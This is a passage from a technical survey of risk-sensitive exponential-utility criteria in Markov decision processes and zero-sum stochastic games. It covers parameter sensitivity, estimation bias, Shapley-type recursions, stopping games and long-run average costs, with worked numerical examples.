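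In a test on a shop that orders stock over ten periods, the method found 20 policies. The best had about a 1.3 in 100,000 chance of earning less than a quarter of the highest achievable mean, compared with 11 in 100,000 for the risk-neutral policy. A policy that keeps track of past earnings could lower this to 0.06 in 100,000, so the exponential criterion is a convenient but inexact substitute for a threshold.

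### Checking the tilted distribution and varying γ

The tilted distribution shows which outcomes contribute most to a result, so it is worth computing before relying on that result. In the geometric example at θ = 0.1, tilting raises the continuation probability from 0.9 to 0.9947 and the average length of the game from 10 steps to 187. Games of more than 100 steps contribute 58% of the exponential value, although they occur about once in 38,000 plays. If the designer did not intend the model to describe games that long, θ is too large.

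The next check is whether the strategy changes with γ. Bäuerle and colleagues study this for one decision maker with finitely many states and actions who maximises the long-run average certainty equivalent, under mixing conditions that make the starting state irrelevant. They prove that the criterion for each stationary policy is continuous in γ and never decreases as γ rises. The values of γ for which a given policy is optimal form a collection of closed intervals. If only one stationary policy is optimal at some γ, it remains optimal for all nearby γ. A small error in γ can therefore change the optimal policy only near a point where policies tie, and choosing the wrong one there loses little because their values are nearly equal.

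Risk neutrality (γ = 0) can be such a point. In one of their examples, the reward at every step is −1, 0 or 1, and the choice among three actions determines whether −1 and 1 each have probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. All three actions have a mean reward of zero, so every policy is optimal at γ = 0. The 0.1 action is best for any negative γ, and the 0.3 action is best for any positive γ. Always taking the 0.2 action is optimal only at γ = 0. If the risk-neutral optimum is unique, however, it stays optimal for small γ of either sign.

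Another of their examples has rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, with these probabilities:

| Action | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Action A is optimal for γ between about −0.96 and 0.96, and B is optimal outside that range. A very cautious player prefers B because the worst outcome is less likely under B, and a very bold one prefers it because the best outcome is more likely. Testing only γ = −2 and γ = 2 would wrongly suggest that the choice does not depend on γ, so it is safer to check a range of values.

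For finite horizons, Marthe and colleagues derive a distance that γ can move without changing the optimal policy, based on how much better the best action is than the alternatives in each state and at each step. They also find that when rewards and transitions are drawn at random, each change in the optimal policy almost surely affects the action in only one state at one step.

These results don't extend to mixed strategies in games. Take a one-step zero-sum game in which player 1 receives 2 if both players choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. Player 1's optimal probability of choosing the first action is 1/(2 + exp(γ)), which is 0.42 at γ = −1, 0.33 at γ = 0 and 0.21 at γ = 1. Any change in γ changes this probability, so the test in a game is how far the strategies and the value move.

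### Are the tail probabilities known well enough?

An analyst who estimates the criterion from data will usually underestimate the risk. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) shows that replacing the expectation with a sample mean understates the entropic risk of a cost on average, because the logarithm is concave. In the paper's simulations of an insurer, the shortfall was larger for more risk-averse insurers and remained significant with 500 recorded losses. In the lottery, a 1-in-40 chance of losing 40 has a certainty equivalent of 8.50 at θ = 0.1. The average estimate from 50 recorded plays is about 7.2, partly because 28% of such samples contain no loss and give an estimate of zero. This sensitivity to rare losses also increases the number of episodes that learning algorithms need.

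A finite sample always gives a finite estimate, even when the true value is infinite. Sadana and colleagues recommend fitting a distribution with a component for the tail and using it to estimate and correct the estimate's bias. They found that simulating from an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit did not correct enough of it.

Small errors in the model can matter as much as missing data. If the true continuation probability in the geometric example is 0.905 instead of 0.9, the mean cost rises by about 5%, but at θ = 0.1 the certainty equivalent goes from 30.3 to infinity. Estimating that probability with a standard error of 0.005, the size of this difference, takes about 3,600 observed steps. The relative entropy between the two models is only about 0.0015, so a small relative entropy does not guarantee that two models have similar certainty equivalents under an exponential criterion.

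Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, provide a bound that does work. It uses the Rényi divergence, a relative of relative entropy that gives more weight to outcomes the model makes too rare. For a true distribution P*, a model P and any θ′ above θ, their inequality for a cost C becomes

(1/θ) ln E*[exp(θC)] ≤ (1/θ′) ln E[exp(θ′C)] + R_α(P*‖P)/(θ′ − θ), with α = θ′/(θ′ − θ),

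where E* averages over P* and E over P, and

R_α(P*‖P) = (1/(α(α − 1))) ln Σ P*(x)^α P(x)^(1−α).

In practice, one evaluates the model at a somewhat higher risk aversion, θ′ instead of θ, and adds a term for the possible model error. Suppose the true continuation probability is 0.905, the model's is 0.9, θ = 0.05 and θ′ = 0.06. The model's value is then 14.55 and the error term is 0.18, which gives a bound of about 14.7, close to the true certainty equivalent of 14.41.

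If γ represents distrust of the model, economists can also test whether the available data are enough to distinguish the tilted distribution from the original. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015) simulates samples of 74 observations from each distribution and measures how often a likelihood-ratio test picks the wrong one. An error rate of 0.5 means that the two are indistinguishable, and the paper accepts a parameter if the rate is at least 0.2. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) measures the difficulty of distinguishing them in years of data. At its chosen parameter, halving the error rate would take about 32 more years of data, so that degree of doubt about the model is reasonable.

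If the two kinds of error are averaged, the test accepts γ = −0.1 in the lottery for anyone who has seen at most 37 draws. It rejects γ = 0.1 after two draws, because the 58% chance of winning implied by that value is easy to distinguish from the true 2.5%. A player who knows the odds can still have γ = 0.1 because they like long shots, but doubt about the odds could not justify that value.

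## Solving zero-sum games with a finite or discounted horizon

In a zero-sum game, player 1 maximises and player 2 minimises the same certainty equivalent of player 1's reward. They can find optimal strategies by working backwards from the last step, as in Shapley's risk-neutral recursion. Under the exponential criterion, however, values multiply from step to step instead of adding up, and with discounting, the risk parameter changes as the game goes on. Bäuerle and Rieder proved the main theorems for both the finite and the discounted game, and their proof also gives an algorithm.

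### Moving the reward into the transition probabilities

Take an undiscounted game of n steps. The exponential of the total reward is a product with one factor exp(γr) per step. Bäuerle and Rieder attach each factor to the transition that follows it, which gives the modified kernel

P̃(s′ | s, a, b) = exp(γ r(s, a, b)) P(s′ | s, a, b).

For each state and pair of actions, these weights sum to exp(γr) instead of 1. If rewards are non-negative and γ is negative, the sum is at most 1, and the missing weight can be interpreted as the probability that the game stops early at that step. The exponential value is then the probability that the game reaches the end, which a risk-averse player 1 tries to make small. For positive γ, the weights can sum to more than 1, so this interpretation fails, but the algebra is the same.

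Let Vₙ(s) be the exponential value of the game with n steps left, so that V₀(s) = 1. If the players use mixed actions μ and ν now and play optimally afterwards, the exponential value is

Σ μ(a) ν(b) Σₛ′ P̃(s′ | s, a, b) Vₙ₋₁(s′), where the first sum runs over all actions a and b.

As in the one-step case described earlier, this expression is bilinear (linear in each player's mixed action), so the minimax theorem applies and it makes no difference which player commits to a mixed action first. The result is the exponential Shapley equation,

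Vₙ(s) = val [ exp(γ r(s, a, b)) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, b) Vₙ₋₁(s′) ].

Here val is again the value of a matrix game, but the players' roles depend on the sign of γ. Player 1 maximises the exponential value if γ is positive and minimises it if γ is negative. The recursion runs as follows:

1. Set V₀(s) = 1 for every state.
2. For each state, compute the matrix in the bracket from the previous round's values.
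3. Solve that matrix game, store the optimal mixed actions, and use its value as the new Vₙ(s).
4. After the last round, take (1/γ) ln Vₙ(s) to get the certainty equivalent.

With finitely many actions, the third step is a linear program. *Zero-sum risk-sensitive continuous-time stochastic games with unbounded payoff and transition rates* (2021) also solves a series of matrix games by linear programming, but for games in continuous time.

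The stored actions are optimal at each step, and together they form a saddle point of the whole game. To see this, suppose γ is positive and player 2 always uses the stored actions. With one step left, player 1 can achieve at most V₁. The weights in P̃ are never negative, so a lower continuation value can't raise the total. With two steps left, player 1 can therefore achieve at most the value of the matrix game built from V₁, which is V₂. Repeating this argument gives a bound of Vₙ with n steps left. The same argument with the players swapped shows that player 1's stored actions guarantee at least Vₙ. For negative γ the inequalities reverse.

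### What the assumptions are for

The argument requires no further assumptions if there are finitely many states and actions. For continuous states and actions, Bäuerle and Rieder assume that action sets are compact and vary continuously with the state, that rewards are continuous and bounded, and that the distribution of the next state depends continuously on the current state and actions.

Compactness ensures that optimal mixed actions exist and that the minimax theorem holds. Without it, the game may have no value. For example, suppose each player names a whole number and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. Against any mixed action, the opponent can name a number high enough to win with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Player 1 therefore can't guarantee more than −1, and player 2 can't hold player 1 below 1, so the game has no value at any γ.

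The minimax theorem also assumes continuity in the actions. Continuity in the state makes Vₙ continuous, so each step of the recursion starts from a continuous function. It also lets the players choose their optimal mixed actions as measurable functions of the state, without which the probabilities of later events would not be well defined.

Bounded rewards keep the exponential values finite and away from zero. In the infinite-horizon game, they also limit how much rewards in the distant future can contribute. A later paper citing Basu and Ghosh covers zero-sum games with unbounded payoffs and varying discount factors, so the boundedness assumption is more convenient than necessary.

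### A game with one step

Bäuerle and Rieder illustrate the effect of γ with a game in which the only randomness comes from the players. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 1 receives:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 4 |

The exponential matrix has rows (e^(5γ), e^(3γ)) and (e^(2γ), e^(4γ)). Each player mixes so that the other is indifferent between both actions. For these rewards, the solution simplifies to

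- p = 1/(1 + exp(γ)), the probability that player 1 chooses Top,
- p(1 − p), the probability that player 2 chooses Left,
- 3 + (1/γ) ln[(1 + exp(2γ))/(1 + exp(γ))], the certainty equivalent of the game.

| γ | Top | Left | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 3.19 |
| 0 (limit) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 3.81 |

A risk-averse player 1 favours Top, whose lower reward is 3, over Bottom, whose lower reward is 2. At γ = −1, keeping the risk-neutral mixture of one half each would guarantee player 1 only 2.64, because player 2 would respond with Left.

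As γ goes to minus infinity, the logarithm in the formula tends to zero and the value tends to 3. As γ goes to plus infinity, the logarithm grows like γ and the value tends to 4. In both limits the players stop randomising, and the two values are the pure max-min and the pure min-max. Without randomising, player 1 can guarantee 3 by choosing Top, and player 2 can hold player 1 to 4 by choosing Right. Bäuerle and Rieder describe the players as agreeing on the worst value for player 1 in the first case and on the best in the second, but this is imprecise, since the worst reward in the matrix is 2 and the best is 5.

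The same limits hold for any finite matrix game. Suppose γ is negative and player 2 mixes evenly over m actions. For each action of player 1, the worst outcome has probability 1/m, so by the bound from the previous section, the certainty equivalent is at most ln(m)/|γ| above that outcome. Player 1 can secure the pure max-min with a pure action, so the value is within ln(m)/|γ| of the pure max-min. For positive γ, an even mixture by player 1 gives the corresponding bound below the pure min-max.

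### Adding a second step

Now suppose that the players play the same game once more, without discounting, but only if their first actions match, meaning Top and Left or Bottom and Right. Otherwise the game ends. Write V₁ for the exponential value of the one-step game. The matrix for the first step then has rows

(e^(5γ) V₁, e^(3γ)) and (e^(2γ), e^(4γ) V₁).

At γ = −1, V₁ is 0.0413, so the rows are about (0.0003, 0.0498) and (0.1353, 0.0008). Player 1 minimises, the value of the matrix game is 0.0366, and the certainty equivalent is −ln 0.0366, about 3.31. The results for all three parameters are:

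| γ | Top at first step | Left at first step | Chance of a second step | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 3.31 |
| 0 (limit) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 7.50 |

The second step adds 0.12 to the value at γ = −1, 1.75 at γ = 0 and 3.69 at γ = 1. The risk-averse player gives little weight to a second game that may not happen. The risk-seeking player values it almost as much as a certain one, which would add 3.81. Player 2 now plays Left more often than in the one-step game. The one-step mixture favours Right, so player 1 could gain against it by switching to Bottom, which would make a match and a second step more likely. Playing Left more often removes this advantage. Player 1's mixture doesn't change because, in this example, Top's reward is exactly 1 higher than Bottom's whether or not the actions match.

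### Discounting makes the parameter part of the state

In a discounted game, separating the first reward from the rest gives

γ(r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …) = γr₀ + (βγ)(r₁ + βr₂ + …).

The sum in the last bracket is the discounted reward of a game that starts one step later, but its parameter is βγ instead of γ. The exponential value therefore has to be a function of both the state and the parameter, and the Shapley equation becomes

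V(s, γ) = val [ exp(γ r(s, a, b)) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′, βγ) ].

Let μ\*(s, γ) and ν\*(s, γ) be optimal mixed actions in this matrix game. At step n, the players use μ\*(s, γβⁿ) and ν\*(s, γβⁿ). Bäuerle and Rieder prove that these strategies form a saddle point of the infinite-horizon game, for both signs of γ. The strategies are Markov but in general not stationary, because the same state calls for different mixed actions at different times. (Their introduction calls the strategies stationary at one point, which is true only if the parameter counts as part of the state.)

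Basu and Ghosh had already proved a similar result in 2014, for countably many states and costs averaged over the players' randomized actions. Bäuerle and Rieder's theorem settles a question about the existence of optimal strategies that they attribute to Basu and Ghosh's paper.

Suppose the players repeat the one-step game above forever with β = 0.9, and their actions don't affect the future. Every entry of the matrix then contains the same continuation factor, so step n reduces to the one-step game with parameter γβⁿ, and the probability of Top is 1/(1 + exp(γβⁿ)). For γ = −1, this probability is 0.73 at the first step (n = 0), 0.64 at n = 5, 0.59 at n = 10 and 0.53 at n = 20. It approaches the risk-neutral value of 0.50 without reaching it.

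Play approaches risk neutrality over time because discounting multiplies the effective risk parameter by β at each step. With β = 0.9, the parameter falls to a tenth of its original size in about 22 steps.

As Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz recount, Jaquette proved that a single decision maker with finitely many states has an optimal policy that becomes stationary after some finite time. The repeated matrix game shows that this result does not extend to games, because an equilibrium mixture can change with every change in γ, while a pure choice stays the same when γ changes slightly.

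Bäuerle and Rieder leave open whether players of discounted games also stop randomising as |γ| grows. In the repeated game, the answer depends on the order of the limits. The mixture at any fixed step becomes pure as |γ| goes to infinity, but for any fixed γ the players eventually mix almost as if they were risk-neutral. With γ = −1000, for example, the effective parameter is about −0.96 after 66 steps.

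### Why the solution is unique

The exponential Shapley equation has a complication that the risk-neutral one lacks. Multiplying V by a positive constant multiplies both sides by that constant, so every solution generates infinitely many others. To pick out the right one, Bäuerle and Rieder use the bounds on rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max and γ is positive, the true value must satisfy

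1 ≤ V(s, γ) ≤ exp(γ r_max/(1 − β)).

As γ tends to zero, both bounds tend to 1, which rules out every other multiple of the solution. The solution is in fact the only one within the bounds. Starting the recursion from the lower bound gives a rising sequence, and starting it from the upper bound gives a falling one. After n rounds the two differ by a factor of exp(γβⁿ r_max/(1 − β)), which tends to 1 as n grows. Any solution within the bounds stays between the two sequences, so it must equal their common limit. For negative γ, the lower bound is exp(γ r_max/(1 − β)) and the upper bound is 1.

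The logarithmic form gives a shorter proof. Write W(s, γ) = (1/γ) ln V(s, γ) for the certainty equivalent. For fixed mixed actions, the right-hand side is the certainty equivalent at γ of the random amount

r(s, a, b) + β W(s′, βγ).

If W changes by at most d at every state and parameter, this amount changes by at most βd. By the monotonicity and shift properties, its certainty equivalent and the value of the game also change by at most βd. The recursion is therefore a contraction with factor β on bounded functions of state and parameter, as in Shapley's case. Restricting W to bounded functions rules out the unwanted solutions, because multiplying V by a constant k adds (ln k)/γ to W, which is unbounded near γ = 0.

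The logarithmic form printed in Bäuerle and Rieder's paper omits the factor β in front of the next state's certainty equivalent. This makes no difference without discounting, but with discounting the printed equation gives wrong values.

### How many steps to compute

The parameter takes only the values γ, βγ, β²γ and so on, so there is no need to solve the equation on a fine grid of parameters. One chooses a number of steps n, sets the value after step n to zero, and works backwards with one matrix game per state and step. Along any path, the ignored rewards are worth between 0 and βⁿ r_max/(1 − β) today. By monotonicity, the certainty equivalent is too low by at most

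βⁿ r_max/(1 − β).

This bound does not depend on γ. With β = 0.9 and r_max = 1, an error of at most 0.01 requires βⁿ ≤ 0.001, which takes 66 steps.

It is more efficient to use the drift towards risk neutrality. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, study a single decision maker who is averse both to chance and to uncertainty about the model, and they use a risk-neutral value for the distant future instead of cutting it off. The same idea works in a zero-sum game. For a reward that varies within a range of length L, Hoeffding's lemma implies that the certainty equivalent and the mean differ by at most |γ|L²/8. After n steps the parameter is γβⁿ and the range is r_max/(1 − β). If the risk-neutral value of the game replaces the zero at step n, the error today is therefore at most

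|γ| β²ⁿ r_max²/(8(1 − β)²).

The exponent is 2n instead of n. In the same example with |γ| = 1, reaching an error of 0.01 requires 34 steps and solving one risk-neutral game, instead of 66 steps.

### The nested criterion gives stationary strategies

Under the nested criterion, the parameter stays at γ, so the value depends on the state alone. For a pair of actions a and b, define

q(a, b) = r(s, a, b) + β ρ(V(s′); γ),

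where the certainty equivalent is over the next state s′. The players then face a one-step game with rewards q(a, b) and parameter γ, and V(s) is the certainty equivalent of that game. With exponentiated entries the game is again bilinear in the mixed actions, so the minimax theorem applies. If V changes by at most d, every q(a, b) changes by at most βd, and so does the value of the one-step game. There is thus exactly one solution, repeated passes converge to it from any starting guess, and the optimal mixed actions in each state form a stationary saddle point.

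*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the standard result that, for a single decision maker, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every state and value iteration approximates its value as closely as desired. In a game, the players may still have to randomise. In the repeated matrix game with β = 0.9 and γ = −1, player 1 chooses Top with probability 0.73 in every round, and the value is 3.19/(1 − 0.9), or 31.9. Under the discounted sum the value is 33.2, and for risk-neutral players it is 35.

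This convenience is one reason the nested criterion is popular. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) contrasts it with the discounted-sum problem, which, according to the paper, has no obvious optimality equation. That is true on the original state space, but the discounted sum also has an equation once the parameter is part of the state, and solving it takes a few dozen rounds in the examples above. Saving computation is therefore a weak reason to prefer the nested criterion for a game small enough to solve exactly.

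### Games that one player can stop

In an undiscounted game without a fixed horizon, the certainty equivalent of the total reward can be infinite. A stopping game avoids this problem by letting one player end the game. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Stopping Games with an Absorbing State* (López-Rivero, Cavazos-Cadena and Cruz-Suárez, 2022) studies such a game with countably many states. At each step, player 2 either stops the game and pays player 1 a terminal reward G(s), or lets it continue, in which case player 1 chooses an action a and receives R(s, a) from player 2, and the state changes. Both kinds of reward are bounded and non-negative. The game also has an absorbing state, which it never leaves and in which all rewards are zero. It reaches this state with probability 1 under every stationary strategy of player 1.

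The value satisfies

W(s) = min { G(s), maxₐ ρ(R(s, a) + W(s′); γ) }.

Player 1 acts only if player 2 has let the game continue, so the players don't need to randomise. The existence proof iterates the equation from W = 0 and doesn't need a contraction. No iteration lowers W, and W can never exceed G, so the iterates converge in every state. A continuity argument shows that the limit solves the equation. Player 2 stops at the first state where W(s) = G(s), and player 1 always takes a maximising action. López-Rivero and his co-authors prove that these strategies form a saddle point with value W. Their proof works for any solution of the equation, and since a zero-sum game has only one value, the solution must be unique.

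The geometric example from the previous section shows what the option to stop is worth. Suppose that player 2 pays 1 per step, that the game reaches the absorbing state after each step with probability 0.1, and that player 1 has no choices. If player 2 never stops, the total payment has a certainty equivalent of 7.2 at γ = −0.1, 10 at γ = 0 and 30.3 at γ = 0.1. With a terminal reward of 20, player 2 lets the game run in the first two cases and stops at once in the third. From about γ = 0.105, the certainty equivalent of never stopping is infinite, but the game still has a value of 20. (A positive γ makes player 1 risk-seeking and player 2 averse to large payments, because player 2 minimises the same certainty equivalent.)

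Some condition must rule out endless play without payments. With a single state, G = 1 and R = 0, the equation reduces to W = min{1, W}, which every number between 0 and 1 satisfies. The true value is 0, because player 2 never stops and never pays. The absorbing state rules this case out, but other conditions can too. *Denumerable Markov stopping games with risk-sensitive total reward criterion* (Torres-Gomar, Cavazos-Cadena and Cruz-Suárez, 2024) drops the absorbing state and places no restriction on the transitions, but requires every running reward to exceed some fixed positive amount, so player 2's total payment is infinite if play continues forever.

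*Nash equilibria in risk-sensitive Markov stopping games under communication conditions* (López-Rivero, Cruz-Suárez and Camilo-Garay, 2024) requires a positive running reward in only one state, but every stationary strategy of player 1 must allow the game to get from any state to any other (the communication condition) and must have a stationary distribution. In the paper's example, the state moves up or down by one on the whole numbers, and player 1 controls the probability of moving up, subject to a limit that keeps the state from drifting to infinity. The absorbing state suits projects that end by themselves, a minimum running reward suits contracts with a fixed fee, and the communication condition suits systems that keep returning to the same states.

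### Errors that are easy to make

The current reward must be exponentiated before it is averaged over the players' mixed actions. In a one-step game, averaging first removes γ from the problem, so the matrix game above would have the value 3.5 and the risk-neutral strategies at every γ. In longer games, averaging first also ignores the dependence between the current reward and the next state. Suppose that a player tosses a fair coin to choose between receiving 1 now and nothing at the next step, or nothing now and 1 at the next step. Without discounting, the total is 1 in either case. But at γ = −1, averaging first gives an exponential value of exp(−0.5) × (1 + exp(−1))/2, and so a certainty equivalent of 0.88 instead of 1.

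The shortcut also undermines the existence proof. In the example, the mixture scores less than either pure choice, so the minimax theorem no longer applies, for the same reason as with the variance penalty discussed earlier. The problem doesn't arise if the current reward is independent of the actions, because averaging then changes nothing. This is why that assumption simplified the 2014 analysis.

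Another error is to keep γ fixed in the discounted recursion. It is hard to notice, because the recursion still converges to a plausible number. In exponential form, three similar expressions can follow the factor exp(γr):

| Expression | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Σ P(s′) V(s′, βγ) | The discounted sum |
| (Σ P(s′) V(s′))^β | The nested criterion |
| Σ P(s′) V(s′)^β | Neither |

The third expression comes from applying the certainty equivalent to r + βW(s′) while treating W as a function of the state alone. It values a bet X that pays out t steps from now at βᵗρ(X; βγ), so it multiplies γ by β once instead of t times. A quick check is to calculate the value of a single distant bet by hand and compare it with the program's output.

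A program can also fail to exchange the players' roles when γ is negative, and a test on a small matrix may not reveal the error. In a two-by-two game in which both players mix, each makes the other indifferent, so the solution is the same whichever player maximises. The matrix game above therefore gives the right answer at γ = −1 even with the roles reversed. A better test is a state in which only player 1 has a choice, between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2.

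Exponential values quickly leave the range of ordinary floating-point numbers, which runs from about exp(−745) to exp(709). If the players repeat the matrix game without discounting, the exponential value overflows after 187 steps at γ = 1. At γ = −1 it becomes zero after about 234 steps, and its logarithm is then minus infinity. Storing certainty equivalents instead avoids both problems. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) writes the one-player recursion in this form, taking one certainty equivalent over the next state and then another over the player's own randomised action.

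In a game, the first of these gives a matrix of certainty equivalents q(a, b). Subtracting the largest value of γq(a, b) from every exponent before exponentiating keeps every entry at or below 1. This divides the whole matrix by a constant, so the optimal mixed actions don't change, and the subtracted value is added back after taking the logarithm. Very small entries can still cause numerical errors. If the largest and smallest exponents in a matrix differ by 15, the smallest entry is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ times the largest, which is close to the default tolerance of many linear-programming solvers. A useful check is to compute, in logarithmic form, what each player's mixed action guarantees against every pure reply. The two guarantees should agree, and any gap between them bounds the error in the value of that matrix game.

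## Solving zero-sum games for the long-run average

Most of the literature on the long-run average criterion uses costs. Player 1 pays c(s, a, b) to player 2 at every step, and from a starting state s, player 1 minimises and player 2 maximises

J(s) = lim sup (1/(nθ)) ln E[exp(θ(c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁))] as n grows.

The risk parameter stays constant over time, so stationary strategies are enough in all the existence results below. The value has to be found from the growth rate of the exponential value, because there is no last step to work backwards from.

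### The growth rate as an eigenvalue

Suppose first that both players have fixed stationary strategies and that the cost depends only on the state. The states then form a Markov chain with transition probabilities Q(x, y), and each step spent in state x multiplies the exponential value by exp(θc(x)). Define the matrix

M(x, y) = exp(θ c(x)) Q(x, y).

The exponential value of n steps from x is the sum of row x of Mⁿ. If the chain is finite and irreducible, meaning that it can get from any state to any other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem provides a number λ > 0 and a positive function h with

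λ h(x) = exp(θ c(x)) Σ_y Q(x, y) h(y).

This is the multiplicative Poisson equation, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of M. Applying M n times to h gives λⁿh. Since h lies between two positive constants, every row sum of Mⁿ lies between two constant multiples of λⁿ. If we take logarithms and divide by n, the contribution of these constants tends to zero as n grows, so every starting state has the same long-run average, (ln λ)/θ.

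The equation is easier to interpret as a statement about certainty equivalents. With g = (ln λ)/θ and W(x) = (ln h(x))/θ, it becomes

g + W(x) = c(x) + (1/θ) ln Σ_y Q(x, y) exp(θ W(y)).

Here g is the average cost per step, and W(x) − W(y) is how much worse it is to start in x than in y. As θ tends to zero, the equation becomes the ordinary Poisson equation for the average cost of a Markov chain.

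Take two states with costs 0 and 1, and let the next state be either of them with probability 1/2. At θ = 1, the largest eigenvalue λ is (1 + e)/2, so the risk-sensitive average is ln((1 + e)/2), about 0.62, compared with a mean cost of 0.5. Successive costs are independent, so 0.62 is also the certainty equivalent of a single cost. Now let the chain stay in its current state with probability 0.9. The mean cost is still 0.5, but λ rises to 2.46 and the risk-sensitive average to 0.90, because long runs of cost 1 are much more likely. Under the tilted distribution, the chain spends 99% of its time in the costly state. A model with the right long-run frequencies but the wrong persistence can therefore give a risk-sensitive average that is far off.

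### When the value depends on the starting state

For a risk-neutral player, it is enough that the chain has a single recurrent class, a set of states that it eventually enters and never leaves, because what happens before then does not affect the average. Bäuerle and colleagues warn that this condition may not be enough for risk-sensitive problems. The earlier example of a transient state shows why. The chain incurs a cost of 1 per step in one state, and at each step it has probability 0.1 of moving permanently to a state with zero cost.

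The risk-neutral average is 0. Staying in the costly state for n steps has probability 0.9ⁿ and contributes a factor of exp(θn), so the risk-sensitive average from that state is

J = max{0, 1 + ln(0.9)/θ}.

At θ = 0.5 this is about 0.79, while the average from the free state is 0. The threshold is θ = −ln 0.9, about 0.105, which is also where the certainty equivalent of the total cost in the geometric example became infinite.

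The multiplicative Poisson equation has no positive solution above the threshold. In the free state it reduces to λh = h, so a positive h requires λ = 1. With λ = 1 and θ = 0.5, h in the costly state would have to be −0.34 times its value in the free state. The largest eigenvalue of M is 0.9 exp(0.5), about 1.48, but its eigenvector is zero in the free state.

*A characterization of the optimal risk-sensitive average cost* (Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández, 2005) studies a single decision maker in finite models of this type. It allows any positive θ and assumes a Doeblin condition, which roughly requires that the process reach some common state within a bounded expected time under every policy. It characterises the optimal cost through a minimisation problem instead of solving one eigenvalue equation.

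Giving the free state a tiny probability of returning to the costly one restores irreducibility, but this probability, added for mathematical convenience, then determines the answer. If it is one in a million, the risk-neutral average is about 0.00001, but at θ = 0.5 the risk-sensitive average is 0.79 from both states. Starting from the free state, the certainty equivalent per step is 0.0007 over 20 steps and 0.53 over 100 steps, so the limit is a poor approximation for a 20-step game.

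### From a chain to a game

When both players choose, the multiplicative Poisson equation becomes a Shapley equation,

λ h(s) = val [ exp(θ c(s, a, b)) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, b) h(s′) ],

where player 1 minimises and player 2 maximises. Suppose that there are finitely many states, that a positive h solves the equation, and that player 2 uses the optimal mixed action in every state. Consider the expected product of the exponential of the cost so far and h at the current state. Whatever player 1 does, each step multiplies this quantity by at least λ. Since h lies between two positive constants, the average is at least (ln λ)/θ. If player 1 uses the optimal mixed actions instead, the same argument shows that the average is at most (ln λ)/θ. The two strategies therefore form a stationary saddle point, even against opponents who use the whole history, and λ is unique because the value is.

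The remaining task is to prove that a positive solution exists. Chen and colleagues do this for every positive θ in finite games where every pair of pure stationary strategies gives an irreducible chain. They use the Krein–Rutman theorem, a generalisation of Perron–Frobenius. To get from a solution to a saddle point, they rely on *Zero and Non-zero Sum Risk-sensitive Semi-Markov Games* (2021), which treats finite-state games with random times between moves.

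With finitely many states, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem is enough to solve the Shapley equation. The theorem applies to the set of non-negative functions h whose values sum to 1. Applying the right-hand side of the equation and rescaling the result to sum to 1 maps this set continuously into itself. Irreducibility ensures that the result is never zero everywhere, so it can be rescaled. The map therefore has a fixed point, which solves the equation for some λ. Irreducibility also ensures that h is positive everywhere, because if h were zero in some states, the players' optimal actions there would keep the game among those states forever. This argument for positivity fails in the transient example.

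Irreducibility can be checked without listing every pair of pure strategies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states. For each target state, the check starts with the set of all other states and repeatedly removes any state from which every pair of actions has a positive probability of leaving the current set. The condition holds if this empties the set for every target. If any states remain when no more can be removed, some pair of strategies avoids the target forever, and the condition fails.

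As an example, suppose that player 1 defends two sites, A and B, and player 2 attacks them. While both sites work, the cost is 0, and at each step the defender guards one site and the attacker chooses one to attack. Each site then fails with probability 0.1, never both at once. If the attacker hits an unguarded site, that site's probability of failing rises to 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. An outage costs 1 per step and ends after each step with probability 1/2 at A and 1/4 at B, after which both sites work again. Every pair of strategies can reach all three states, so the game is irreducible. Its solution is:

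| θ | Defender guards A | Attacker chooses A | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Risk-neutral players treat the sites alike, because an unguarded attack on A adds 0.4 to the probability of an outage that lasts two steps on average, while one on B adds 0.2 to the probability of an outage that lasts four. A risk-averse defender worries more about long outages and guards B more often, and the attacker responds by choosing A more often. As θ grows, both players' mixed strategies approach pure ones. Bäuerle and Rieder report that Basu and Ghosh found the same tendency in their long-run average games.

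The strategies change much more than the value does. A defender who keeps the even split at θ = 1 faces an average of 0.76 instead of 0.75. Neither player can shorten an outage at B once it has started, and the chance of an extremely long one keeps the average from falling below 1 + ln(0.75), about 0.71.

### Letting the discount factor tend to one

Another way to prove existence is to solve discounted games and let the discount factor β tend to 1. Discounting does not have to follow the players' actual preferences here, since it only serves as a mathematical device. Keep θ fixed and let W_β(s) be the value of the one-step game in which player 1 pays

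c(s, a, b) + β W_β(s′)

and both players use the certainty equivalent at θ. As a discounted criterion, this recursion is one of the errors described earlier, but it is convenient here because it is a contraction with factor β and its solution depends on the state alone.

W_β grows without bound as β tends to 1, so it needs normalising. Choose a reference state s\* and write h_β(s) = W_β(s) − W_β(s\*). Subtracting βW_β(s\*) from both sides of the recursion gives, for fixed mixed actions,

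(1 − β) W_β(s\*) + h_β(s) = (1/θ) ln E[exp(θ(c + β h_β(s′)))].

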